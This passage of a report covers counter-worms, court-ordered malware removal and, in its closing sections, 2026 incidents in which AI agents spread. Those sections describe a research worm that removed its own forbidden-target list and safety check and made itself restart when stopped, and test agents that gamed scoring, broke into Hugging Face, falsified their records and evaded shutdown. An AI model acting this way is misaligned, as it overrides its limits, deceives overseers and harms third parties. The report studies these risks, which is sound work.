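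The verified rules were the most original part, and no earlier counter-worm had anything comparable. They would set where an agent could go and when it had to stop, and researchers would prove mathematically that it obeyed them. Keromytis told bidders that an agent might stay on a device to keep out other malware, but only for a limited time. A proof can show only that an agent follows its rules, which may still be unwise or depend on a wrong guess about the network. Keromytis said the rules would also cover whether and how to act on critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. He said questions of legal authority were outside the programme's technical scope, which left some of the hardest decisions to whoever used the technology.

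HACCS agents probably wouldn't count as worms. They would move from device to device inside a network, but operators would choose each network and insert the agent there. DARPA did not ask for agents that would go on to find the next infected network themselves. This design gives up exponential growth across the internet so that a person decides where each agent starts. That makes HACCS easier to control than Hajime, as long as operators don't automate the decision.

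The security company ESET has proposed the term "righteous malware" for code that a government deploys for its own benefit and to the target's detriment, as distinct from a good virus, which is meant to help. HACCS doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its agents would remove malware from the owner's devices, but mainly to protect other people from attack.

DARPA awarded contracts for the work worth $7.3 million to Sotera Defense Solutions and $6.5 million to Aarno Labs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA hires two trusted computing companies to devise cyber security* (2018). Defense One (2018) reported that a third company, Packet Forensics, received $1.2 million to find and identify botnets. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.2 million for the programme in 2018, $19 million in 2019 and a request for $22.5 million in 2020.

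Much less is known about the results. The 2019 budget document included plans to test the agents in synthetic and contained environments, and the programme was supposed to end with a demonstration in a military exercise. In August 2020 a DARPA official told Janes that it was making progress. DARPA's web page *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* now lists the programme as complete, without indicating whether it met any of its targets. Keromytis had said that the technology would go to partners with the legal authority to use it. They might well keep any operation secret, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that nobody has used the technology.

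### Vigilante: spreading proof instead of code

Microsoft Research took a different approach in a system called Vigilante, which despite its name does not enter anybody's machine. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005), in *Vigilante*, wanted to warn computers about a new worm as quickly as the worm could spread, without asking them to trust the sender or run a stranger's repair program. It works as follows:

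1. Some computers run specially modified versions of ordinary software, which track data arriving from the network. If that data is about to take control of the program, the computer treats it as an attack.
2. The computer turns the attack into an alert, which contains the messages that set it off and a description of how they gain control.
3. It sends the alert to other computers in the system, which pass it on.
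4. Each recipient replays the messages against an isolated copy of its own software. If the attack works there, the alert is genuine.
5. The recipient then analyses how the attack worked and builds its own filter to block it.

A false alert fails at the fourth step, no matter who sent it. This largely removes the false-alarm problem that Weaver and Ellis found with automatic counter-worms. The design also has no signing key that a thief could use to command every machine. If one computer builds a faulty filter, the others do not have to install it.

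Costa and colleagues tested Vigilante with the attacks used by Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, and simulated it on a large network. They found it could contain fast worms even if only a small proportion of computers ran software to detect attacks. These were laboratory results, and Vigilante does not seem to have gone into general use.

Vigilante would have done little against Mirai. It detects attacks that seize control of a program through a software flaw, but Mirai logged in with factory passwords, which the program is designed to accept. Vigilante also protects only computers whose owners have installed it, and does not clean those already infected. Even if a manufacturer wanted to include it, a cheap camera would probably lack the memory to replay attacks against a second copy of its software.

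## Removing malware by court order, without a worm

Microsoft's Vigilante did not clean infected machines, but police forces have done so with court permission since 2011, removing malware from thousands of strangers' computers without releasing a worm. Usually the infected machines contact a server that the police have taken over, and the server replies with a command that the malware already obeys. This method needs no scanning and does not affect uninfected machines. A private person who sent the same command would probably be committing a crime.

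### Why good intentions are not a defence

The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to send code to a computer and intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so closing a router's Telnet service or forcing a Windows computer to restart could count, even if the owner ends up better off. Another clause covers people who break in on purpose and cause damage and loss by accident, and loss includes what the owner spends on investigating. Intentional or reckless damage becomes a felony once it affects ten computers in a year, a threshold a worm could reach within minutes.

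Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is at least as strict. Section 3 makes it an offence to do something unauthorised to a computer while intending to impair the operation of the computer or any program on it, or being reckless about doing so. Read literally, this protects malware too, because malware is a program. Only someone responsible for the computer can give permission.

Neither act makes an exception for a helpful motive. Robert Morris, the student who released one of the first internet worms in 1988, said he had meant no harm. An American appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he had meant to enter the computers, not to damage them. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had probed a charity's website because he feared it was fraudulent. The judge accepted that he meant no harm and convicted him with regret, taking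 his motive into account when fining him £400.

It can also influence whether prosecutors bring a case. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines to include correcting a flaw. Someone who released a counter-worm might appeal to this policy, but it covers only work designed to avoid harm to the public, and it does not bind the courts. They could also plead necessity, but that defence normally requires an imminent harm and no lawful way to prevent it, so it would be hard to apply to a worm that runs for months on routers that might never have attacked anyone.

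The American act does exempt properly authorised work by law enforcement agencies, which is why the FBI may do what Wifatch's authors could not.

### The proposal to let victims hack back

In 2017 Representatives Tom Graves, a Republican from Georgia, and Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Graves thought existing law left hacking victims too helpless. The bill would have given victims of persistent intrusions a defence against criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or destroy stolen copies of their own files. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first and could still have been sued.

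Supporters of the bill argued that the police investigate only a small share of intrusions, while the victim is often the first to see one and has the strongest reason to stop it. They also believed that some companies were already hacking back in secret, and the bill would have brought those companies under some supervision.

Critics replied that victims often identify the wrong attacker. Hackers usually work through other people's computers, so a company following the trail might break into a hospital's server. A defence under American law would also not protect the company in a foreign court, and a company that hit back at a hostile government's hackers could start a conflict it could not end. Michael Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency, warned Congress that letting companies hit back would be like putting more gunfighters on the street in the Wild West.

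To address the objection about bystanders, the bill distinguished the attacker's computer from an "intermediary" one, which the attacker had used but did not own. A victim could do little more than reconnaissance on an intermediary. But nearly every device in a botnet is an intermediary, so even this bill would not have legalised Welchia or Hajime. It died in committee, as did a second version that Graves introduced in 2019.

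In August 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would recruit private-sector hackers against cybercriminals. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, thought a Russian-speaking ransomware group would be a suitable target, but noted that the administration's memo left open how the government would choose among targets. Companies can also go to court themselves. Google persuaded a federal judge that it was likely to win a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim against a botnet's operators.

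### Coreflood, 2011

Coreflood was a botnet of Windows computers that recorded what people typed and used their banking passwords to steal money. It had operated for nearly a decade when the American government took it over in April 2011. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* sets out the legal basis. Prosecutors sued 13 unnamed operators for fraud and illegal interception. They obtained warrants for the control servers and 29 domain names, and a temporary restraining order that let the government respond to the infected computers. Federal law allows such civil orders against continuing fraud and interception. Prosecutors later cited the same kind of authority against other botnets, as in the department's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* against two operators known as "flux" and "flux2".

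The operation worked as follows:

1. The government redirected Coreflood's domain names to a substitute server.
2. Each infected computer contacted that server to ask for orders, as the malware had programmed it to do.
3. If the computer's address was in the United States, the server told Coreflood to stop running.
4. Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted, contacted the server again and received the same order.

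The malware also had an uninstall command, which would have been more useful. The FBI had tested the command on computers it infected for the purpose. Neumiller (2011) told the court in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* that the command also undid some of Coreflood's changes to Windows and did not affect the owner's files. But the government was wary of deleting anything. Barry Greene, whose non-profit organisation ran the substitute server, told Krebs on Security that officials wanted only to make the program exit. Greene called this "baby steps".

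The FBI therefore asked for written permission before uninstalling. It sent internet providers the IP addresses of customers whose computers had contacted the server, with a notice to pass on, and sent foreign police the addresses in their countries. It contacted organisations directly if it could identify them from public records, including about 17 state and local agencies, some 20 hospital or health care companies and hundreds of businesses. Owners could also opt out of the order and keep Coreflood running.

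By June 2011 the FBI had sent about 19,000 commands to uninstall Coreflood to computers at 24 organisations that had consented, and none of them reported a problem, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The number of computers cleaned may be lower than the 19,000 given in the article's headline, because some may have received the command more than once. Hundreds of other organisations had not given consent, perhaps because many had removed Coreflood themselves.

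Daily contacts with the server from infected American computers fell by nearly 90 per cent in ten days. The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (Justice Department, 2011) presents this as evidence that the order worked. But contacts from abroad also fell, by more than 75 per cent, and the server never sent those computers a stop command, so most of the decline must have had causes other than the command. The most likely is that Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus programs caught up with it. Many office computers would also have been off on the last day counted, which was Good Friday.

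The stop command still helped owners who were trying to clean up. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, and could repair them without also having to stop an active theft of data. But the command worked only while the server was running. When the FBI asked to shut the server down in June, it acknowledged that Coreflood would start running again on every computer that still had it, though the seizure of the domain names would keep the stolen data from reaching the operators.

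### Emotet, 2021

German police went further with Emotet, a botnet that spread by email and whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. On 26 January 2021, police in several countries seized its servers. Germany's Federal Criminal Police, the BKA, replaced the malware on some of these servers with its own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine Emotet update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals and connected them to a police server.

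The file also contained an uninstall routine set for 25 April. The three-month delay let the police collect evidence and gave owners time to look for anything else Emotet had installed. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the routine deleted the service and the registry entry that made Emotet start with Windows, tried and failed to move the malware to another folder, and then exited. *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by one of the Frankfurt prosecutors on the case, describes the malware as remaining on each computer "in quarantine". Either way, Emotet no longer ran, but the failed move suggests that the police had not tested every part of the routine thoroughly. No detailed account of their tests seems to be public.

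The legal authority was more complicated than in the Coreflood case. According to Bertram, a German court issued a "hybrid" order that combined seizing evidence with using technical means and covered systems the police had not yet discovered. Dutch police used a new law that let them hack. Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had exceeded its powers by altering victims' computers, and wanted the courts to review the operation even though it had succeeded. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the police file for the security company Malwarebytes, also thought that sending code through a botnet was a difficult matter.

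How many computers the file cleaned is uncertain. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* gives 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, more than 45,000 of them in the United States, but this is a count of IP addresses collected over nine and a half months. Bertram said more than 50,000 systems were redirected to the police server. Internet providers were supposed to notify the owners, after national response teams identified the providers from IP addresses the police gave them.

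The police file did not remove ransomware or any other program already installed through Emotet. It also stopped the operators only until November 2021, when they began rebuilding the botnet using computers infected by another botnet, TrickBot.

### Web shells on Exchange servers, 2021

In the spring of 2021 the FBI removed malware from servers in the United States without first asking their owners. Hackers had used new flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, to install web shells. These are small scripts that let an intruder send commands to a server through a web page. Microsoft published patches on 2 March. Many owners installed them or removed the scripts, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had web shells a month later.

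On 9 April a federal court in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to delete them. The warrant relied on a December 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure that lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers if they are in five or more judicial districts. Before that, the FBI would generally have needed a warrant in each district.

The FBI already knew where the scripts were and what passwords they used. It connected to each script, copied it as evidence and used it to send a command that made the server delete the script. The FBI said in its warrant application that it had tested the code and reviewed it with an outside expert. Afterwards it emailed the owners whose addresses it could find and asked internet providers to tell the rest. It announced the operation on 13 April and said only that it involved hundreds of servers.

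This was a little like what Cheese had done in 2001, when it entered Linux servers through a back door and closed it. But the FBI sent its commands only to servers on a list, and nothing spread from one to the next. Like Cheese, the FBI left the original flaw open. It did not look for other malware or install Microsoft's patch, so any server still unpatched could be hacked again the same day.

### PlugX, 2023–2025

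The removal of PlugX is the official operation closest to the counter-worm cases, because the version that police removed was itself a worm. Hackers working for the Chinese government, often called Mustang Panda, used PlugX for spying. In 2020 they made it copy itself onto USB drives so it could reach computers with no internet connection. It infected any Windows computer whose user opened it from such a drive, and then infected other drives plugged into that computer.

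The hackers abandoned this version, but it continued to spread. Every copy contacted the same internet address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that address, and within weeks hundreds of thousands of other addresses had sent it PlugX requests. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* describes its spread.

Sekoia could also send the worm commands. Aimé and Meslay (2024) explained in *Unplugging PlugX* that PlugX encrypted its traffic with a two-part key. One part was the same in every copy and the server supplied the other, so anyone who controlled the server's address could produce commands that the worm would accept. Leaving the worm alone was therefore dangerous too, because anyone else who obtained the address or could intercept traffic to it would have had the same power over every infected computer.

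Aimé and Meslay considered two ways to remove the worm. The first was to send its built-in self-delete command, which took a single reply from the server. This would clean the computer but not any infected USB drive, which could reinfect the computer the next time somebody used it. The second was to send a new program that would also clean the drives plugged in at that moment and restore the owner's files on them. This was more thorough but much more intrusive, because it meant running Sekoia's own code on a stranger's computer and moving files on a drive that might belong to somebody else. A mistake could destroy the only copy of a document.

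The second method would also have been incomplete. SecurityWeek pointed out that the cleaning program would not stay on the computer, so it would miss any drive that someone plugged in later. Neither method could reach computers that were never online. To clean those, Sekoia's program would have had to copy itself onto USB drives as PlugX did, which would have made it a counter-worm. This is probably the best case for a counter-worm in the official record, since only a program that travelled on the drives could have followed the infection everywhere. But nobody could have corrected or recalled it once it reached an isolated network, and many of those networks are isolated because they are sensitive.

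Sekoia did not want to decide alone for more than 170 countries, so it offered each government the records of infections on its territory and let it choose whether to act. Security Affairs reports this approach as "sovereign disinfection". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for the records, and the campaign mainly used the simpler method to limit the risks.

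Ten countries had carried out disinfections by late December 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports 59,475 disinfection payloads sent to 5,539 internet addresses, nearly 11 per address. Some addresses must have served many computers, and infected drives may also have reinfected computers that had already deleted the worm.

Before using the self-delete command in the United States, the FBI tested it and concluded that it did not disturb a computer's legitimate functions or collect the contents of files. Courthouse News reported that the command made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and remove itself. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants for the operation between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, presumably because each warrant is valid for at most 14 days.

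The Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* quotes a count of at least 45,000 American IP addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023. The difference doesn't measure how many infected computers the FBI missed, because one computer can use several addresses over a year and some owners would have removed the worm themselves. The Record reported that owners learned of the deletion afterwards through their internet providers, because the government kept the operation secret until January.

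### When the malware will not take orders

Coreflood and PlugX were easy to command because neither checked who sent the commands. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) noted that many newer botnets already required authentication, as Wifatch and Hajime later did. A signature that protects owners from criminals also makes it harder for the police to help those owners. Even with a court's permission, the police could not command Hajime without its author's key and would have to break into each device separately, an approach that DARPA's HACCS programme aimed to make practical.

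Police and their partners can sometimes isolate a botnet that they can't command. Sality, a computer virus from 2003, built a peer-to-peer botnet whose operator signed the programs it distributed. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and several other police forces, cut more than 15,000 infected machines off from the operator. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that Sality checked the signature on a program but never checked whether a machine claiming to belong to the network was really infected. Each infected machine kept a list of others and tested every 40 minutes whether they still answered. CrowdStrike made the machines drop the genuine entries and replaced them with its own servers.

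Sality had a private network, so CrowdStrike could sabotage it without harming anyone else's. A similar attack on Hajime would have disrupted BitTorrent's public directory.

But isolating the machines did not clean them, and CrowdStrike warned that malware already on them would stay active. Sality's most recent payload replaced cryptocurrency addresses that victims copied with the operator's own, so some victims may still be sending him money. The virus can presumably also still spread through shared folders and USB drives, because it could always do so without the operator's help. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports seizures of domain names but does not identify the legal authority for altering the machines' lists.

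Even with a warrant, the FBI could not ensure that routers stayed secure after a restart or reset, the same problem that had defeated Wifatch and Hajime. In December 2023 it removed malware from hundreds of American routers in the KV botnet, which Chinese hackers had used to hide their attacks on infrastructure, and changed settings to keep the malware from returning. The Justice Department said that a restart would undo the changes and leave the router open to infection again. A month later, in an operation against a target linked to Russian military intelligence, the FBI blocked remote access to hundreds of other routers with firewall rules that owners could reverse. If an owner reset the router and kept the factory password, it would be as easy to enter as before.

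### Borders and delay

A warrant from an American judge covers computers in the United States, so the FBI sent Coreflood's stop command only to American addresses. Most countries with PlugX infections never took part in the cleanup. Emotet was an exception because infected computers everywhere downloaded the German file. That made the operation far more effective, but it also meant that code approved by a German court ran in countries whose courts had not considered it. The FBI was a partner and did not object, but a government with worse relations with Germany might have treated the file as an attack.

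Counter-worms can clean computers in any country, but doing so disregards the governments of those countries. A compromise is to clean the servers that distribute the malware and notify the owners of infected computers. In November 2026 the American government and its partners removed Gootloader, which helps ransomware gangs get into companies, from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites that had been infecting visitors. The malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, is working with internet providers to reach the owners.

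These operations are also slow. Sality ran for more than 20 years before anyone disabled it, and Sekoia controlled PlugX's address for 11 months before the first American warrant. The courts don't seem to be the main cause. The FBI had its Exchange warrant 38 days after Microsoft published the patches, and much of that time was spent waiting for owners to act and finding those who had not. Even so, 38 days is far too slow for a worm that doubles every ten minutes, though counter-worms often came too late for an outbreak as well. Court orders suit malware that stays on machines for months or years. Once the police control the channel, they can reach every infected machine the next time it makes contact.

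Botnet operators can also rebuild their networks. Uren describes a cycle in which the American government discovers and disrupts a Chinese botnet and the hackers replace it. A sister network of the KV botnet has more than doubled in size since the FBI's operation. Aisuru and Kimwolf recovered from the takedown of March 2026. The Justice Department estimated that the botnets it was disrupting in that operation contained more than three million devices.

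### Acting without asking

The FBI has become more willing to remove malware without the owner's consent. In 2011 it would stop Coreflood without asking but uninstall it only with the owner's written consent. In 2021 it deleted web shells before telling the owners, and it did the same with PlugX. Owners of infected machines are hard to find and often do not reply, so requiring written consent would have left most of the malware in place. In the FBI's defense, none of its operations is known to have damaged a computer.

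Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the 2016 change to the rule on remote warrants because it would let a single judge authorize the government to hack thousands of people who were victims of a crime, not suspects. Judges hear only the government's side in such cases, and an owner who learns about the search months later cannot stop it. These objections are serious, but they apply much more strongly to a counter-worm. The FBI had to describe its command to a judge, limit it to infected machines and stop on a fixed date, and an owner who thinks the FBI broke a server knows whom to complain to.

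Germany has put such powers into law. The Bundestag passed a cybersecurity act on 12 November 2026 (*Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz*, 2026), and the upper house approved it eight days later (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026). The bill the government sent to parliament in June (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, 2026) let federal police read, delete or alter data on other people's systems without the owners' knowledge if the data was connected with an attack. It required the police to confine themselves to that data where possible, reverse their changes if they could, and protect their tools against misuse.

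The bill required a court order only for entering private systems in a way that made it possible to collect data. It defined private systems as those that could reveal a good deal about a person's life. A laptop would clearly qualify, but a cheap router or camera might not, so the police could perhaps clean those without a court order. In an emergency they could act first and had three days to get a court's approval. The think tank interface criticised an earlier draft for giving several agencies overlapping powers without binding rules on how to coordinate. Two agencies could then work on the same infected machine without knowing about each other, a problem that was also fairly common with worms.

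## AI agents that spread: experiments and incidents of 2026

The worms of the 2000s and 2010s could enter a machine only by methods their creators had programmed. An AI agent, an AI model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, can work out a method for each machine it encounters. In June 2026, a group based mainly at the University of Toronto reported releasing a worm built around such an agent on an isolated test network. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. That intrusion did not involve a worm, but it showed how far agents can exceed their task, which matters to anyone considering sending them into other people's machines.

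### A worm with no fixed method of entry

Researchers had already made AI systems pass harmful content to one another. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Morris II, a text that gets an AI email assistant to leak data and forward the text to other assistants. It also describes Agent Smith, an image that spread to almost all of a simulated population of up to a million agents. Both attacks targeted the AI systems and did not take over the computers they ran on.

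In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues instead used AI as the attacker. Their agent examines a machine, guesses how it might be vulnerable and tries to get in. If it fails, it revises the plan or moves on to another machine. If it succeeds, it installs a copy of itself, which then looks for its own targets.

Welchia had two ways in and Hajime had ten, so an administrator who closed all of a worm's routes was safe from it. Nobody can list every route for the AI worm, which can look for another when one is closed. The test machines had unpatched software, but also careless settings and passwords reused from other machines, which patches don't fix. The worm can also use weaknesses disclosed after its AI model was trained. The test included three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, and the worm could consult published information about them.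 It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that defenders can still cut off the worm's routes by dividing the network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines or patching. The first three don't require knowing which flaw the worm will try next.

The worm used an open-weight AI model from 2025, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The model fitted on a single powerful graphics processor. When the worm captured a machine with such a processor, it could install the model there, and copies of the worm on smaller machines sent their queries to it. An AI company can normally refuse a dangerous request or close the sender's account, but neither measure affects a model running on a captured machine.

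### How far it spread

The test network consisted of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware). They included Linux and Windows machines and four small devices, among them a printer and a camera. Guan and colleagues started one copy of the worm on a separate machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

On average the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines, or 70 per cent of the network, and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent. The paper gives 73.8 per cent for full control, which seems to be a share of the machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The runs reached about five generations of copies on average and seven at most, counting copies made by the original worm as the first generation.

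Despite these totals, most individual attempts failed. In 954 attempts, the worm correctly identified the weakness 785 times, gained full control 346 times and installed a copy 306 times. Mistakes in the code the model wrote caused most of the failed break-ins. The worm did well overall because other copies returned to the same machine and tried something slightly different. Even so, two of the Linux servers were each compromised only once in all 15 runs, after about 50 attempts apiece.

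In a defensive worm, those failures would be harmful, because each one means it has run improvised code against a machine whose owner never asked for help. Guan and colleagues attributed three failures to a target that was no longer working properly, probably because of an earlier attempt. That count is small, but it includes only damage that interfered with the worm. Welchia's author could at least test its two exploits before release, and one of them still crashed web servers.

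The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer infected most of its targets across the internet in ten minutes. Each target required hundreds of queries to the AI model. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially as the equations for ordinary worms predict. This is probably because the equations assume every new copy adds its own scanning, but this worm's copies shared a fixed amount of computing power, enough for about ten queries at a time in each run. New copies gave the worm more places to attack from but no additional computing power.

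A worm in the wild could add computing power by taking over machines with graphics processors. The main experiment did not test this, because the researchers had too few processors to equip every machine that was supposed to have one. In a separate test, they gave the worm administrator passwords for those machines, and it set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. How fast such a worm would grow on a real network therefore depends on how many suitable processors it can find, which nobody has measured.

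The test conditions also favoured the worm. Every machine was meant to have at least one exploitable weakness, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software or active defence. But the researchers used a fairly small model and left out anything that would have helped the worm hide. A newer model would probably make fewer coding mistakes, so the five days offer little lasting reassurance.

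### What a defensive copy could do

The experiment strengthens one part of the case for counter-worms. If malware had closed one weakness, an adaptive counter-worm could look for another and so recover infected machines that a worm with fixed methods could not enter. The worm in the experiment also took over the four small devices a total of 50 times in 15 runs, so an AI-driven worm can take over devices too weak to run an AI model themselves.

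But an adaptive attacker could use the same ability to get back in. Closing the hole that the malware used worked against Blaster because Blaster could exploit only that one. Against a worm that looks for new weaknesses, the defender would have to find and fix all of them, since the attacker needs only one to get in. Neither side could then be sure of keeping control of a machine, as in the model by Zheng and colleagues.

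Guan and colleagues tested a worm that only had to enter machines and copy itself, skipping those that already had a copy. They did not test repair. Nobody seems to have published a test in which one spreading agent removes another, or fixes a stranger's computer without breaking anything on it.

A defensive worm would also burden the owners more than Hajime, which used only a little bandwidth. The model in the experiment needed a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A defensive worm that ran on one would take expensive equipment away from its owner's work and compete with the malicious worm for the same machines.

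### How the researchers contained it

Guan and colleagues contained the worm from the host computers that ran the virtual machines, because they expected it to gain full control of everything inside those machines. The hosts blocked all traffic the experiment did not need. When the worm tried to download software from the internet, it received stored copies instead. A further layer blocked outgoing connections from the laboratory's servers. The worm also needed a permit from one of the hosts before it could start, to prevent anyone from accidentally running it elsewhere. Automatic checks confirmed that these safeguards were still working.

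The group consulted university officials and informed the Canadian government before publishing. They withheld much of the worm's design and are arranging for vetted researchers to apply for access.

The researchers had good reason to put controls outside the worm's reach. The worm's program contained a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack, and several times the agent found the list and removed the address it was trying to attack. It also removed a safety check that was failing by mistake on some machines and preventing new copies from starting there. Nobody had told it to do either. The outside controls worked, and no copy left the laboratory.

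These episodes cast doubt on most of the control methods proposed for counter-worms. Aitel's list of permitted addresses, Yamaguchi's limited lifespan and Welchia's end date are all built into the worm. DARPA wanted to prove mathematically that its agents would obey their rules, but such a proof applies to the program as written, and an agent with full control of a machine may be able to rewrite the program. A worm on the open internet has no host computer above it that its author controls. The same would be true of a self-spreading defence against rogue AI (AI acting outside human control), which the research organisation RAND has examined.

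This evidence is limited because the agent's goal was to spread, and the paper does not describe any attempt to train the model to leave its own safeguards alone. A defensive agent with such training might behave better, but its author would still have to trust the model on machines where nobody could check what it did.

Stopping the worm was difficult even in the laboratory. In one run, the researchers accidentally packed administrator passwords for the test network into the worm's files. The agent found them and shared them with the other copies, which spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to shut down every copy by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. The researchers left this run out of their results. The shutdown order sent to Mozi had also missed some copies, but this network had only 33 machines, and the researchers owned all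 of them.

In two other runs, the agent set up a copy to restart automatically if somebody stopped it, although nobody had asked for this. Hajime's author took about 18 months to add a comparable feature.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to be isolated from the rest, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved as specified. OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents these impossible tasks, and many of those agents began looking for a way to cheat.

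METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages through an internal software store. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some became organisers, including one that sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the rest useful information.

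The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours they could produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find details of the scoring that would help them get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

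The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, reasoning that the research would help the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

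The number of attackers grew because agents that were already running found the message board and joined the attack, so this was not a self-replicating worm. OpenAI's test runs had started all of the agents, and neither investigation describes an agent installing a copy of itself at Hugging Face. When a large share of the runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, whereas a worm's copies would have kept running.

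On 19 July, a separate group of agents running a different model found access keys that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator control of OpenAI's software store. No program had copied itself from one group to the other. Anyone shutting down a group of agents therefore has to find both the agents and what they left behind.

METR's account has weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, too little time to read all the records themselves, so they used AI agents to read most of them. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The records covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. About 7 per cent of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified small parts of them, apparently to test a way to fool the scoring system.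 The overall numbers are probably sound, but the details about motive are less certain.

The falsified records would be a practical problem for a counter-worm's author. Guan and colleagues did not trust their worm's reports, so they inspected each machine separately to confirm what had happened. Someone who had sent agents to clean a million strangers' computers could not do that, and might have only the agents' reports as evidence that the job was done.

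### Late warnings and a slow shutdown

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Some agents had used the software store to leave messages in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but decided to let the run continue. On 5 July, after the store had failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the store offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages.

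Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI reports that it noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI then stopped the test, rebuilt compromised machines and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents created. By 23 July it thought it had shut down every model in the family mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

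OpenAI owned the computers the agents ran on and could switch them off, but it took the company more than a week to discover what the agents had done and longer to stop them all. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside a test environment, and that researchers doubted that better security controls alone would prevent further incidents.

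### Ways to lose control of an agent

OpenAI's agents had a legitimate task and pursued it by unacceptable means. A defensive agent could do the same. If its operator measured success by the number of machines cleaned, it might enter machines that didn't need cleaning, or falsify the count.

Someone else could also take control. An attacker needed the author's signing key to take over Hajime's network, but an AI agent reads and acts on text it finds on the machines it enters, so someone might be able to redirect it by leaving misleading text there. Morris II works on email assistants in roughly this way. Signing the operator's commands would not prevent this, because the agent would not be treating the text as a command from its operator.

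Large numbers of agents can also behave in ways that none would alone. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given unrelated tasks but joined a project that others had begun. If two governments released defensive agents, the agents might treat each other as intruders and disrupt the networks both governments were trying to protect.

To escape its operator's control permanently, an agent would have to find computing power, avoid detection and keep pursuing its goal for weeks or months while people tried to remove it. The Toronto worm could obtain computing power but did not try to hide, and people tried to remove it only in the run with the leaked passwords. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers. Neither case shows that an AI agent can already survive indefinitely on the internet, though both show some of the abilities it would need.

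### Defensive AI that stays put

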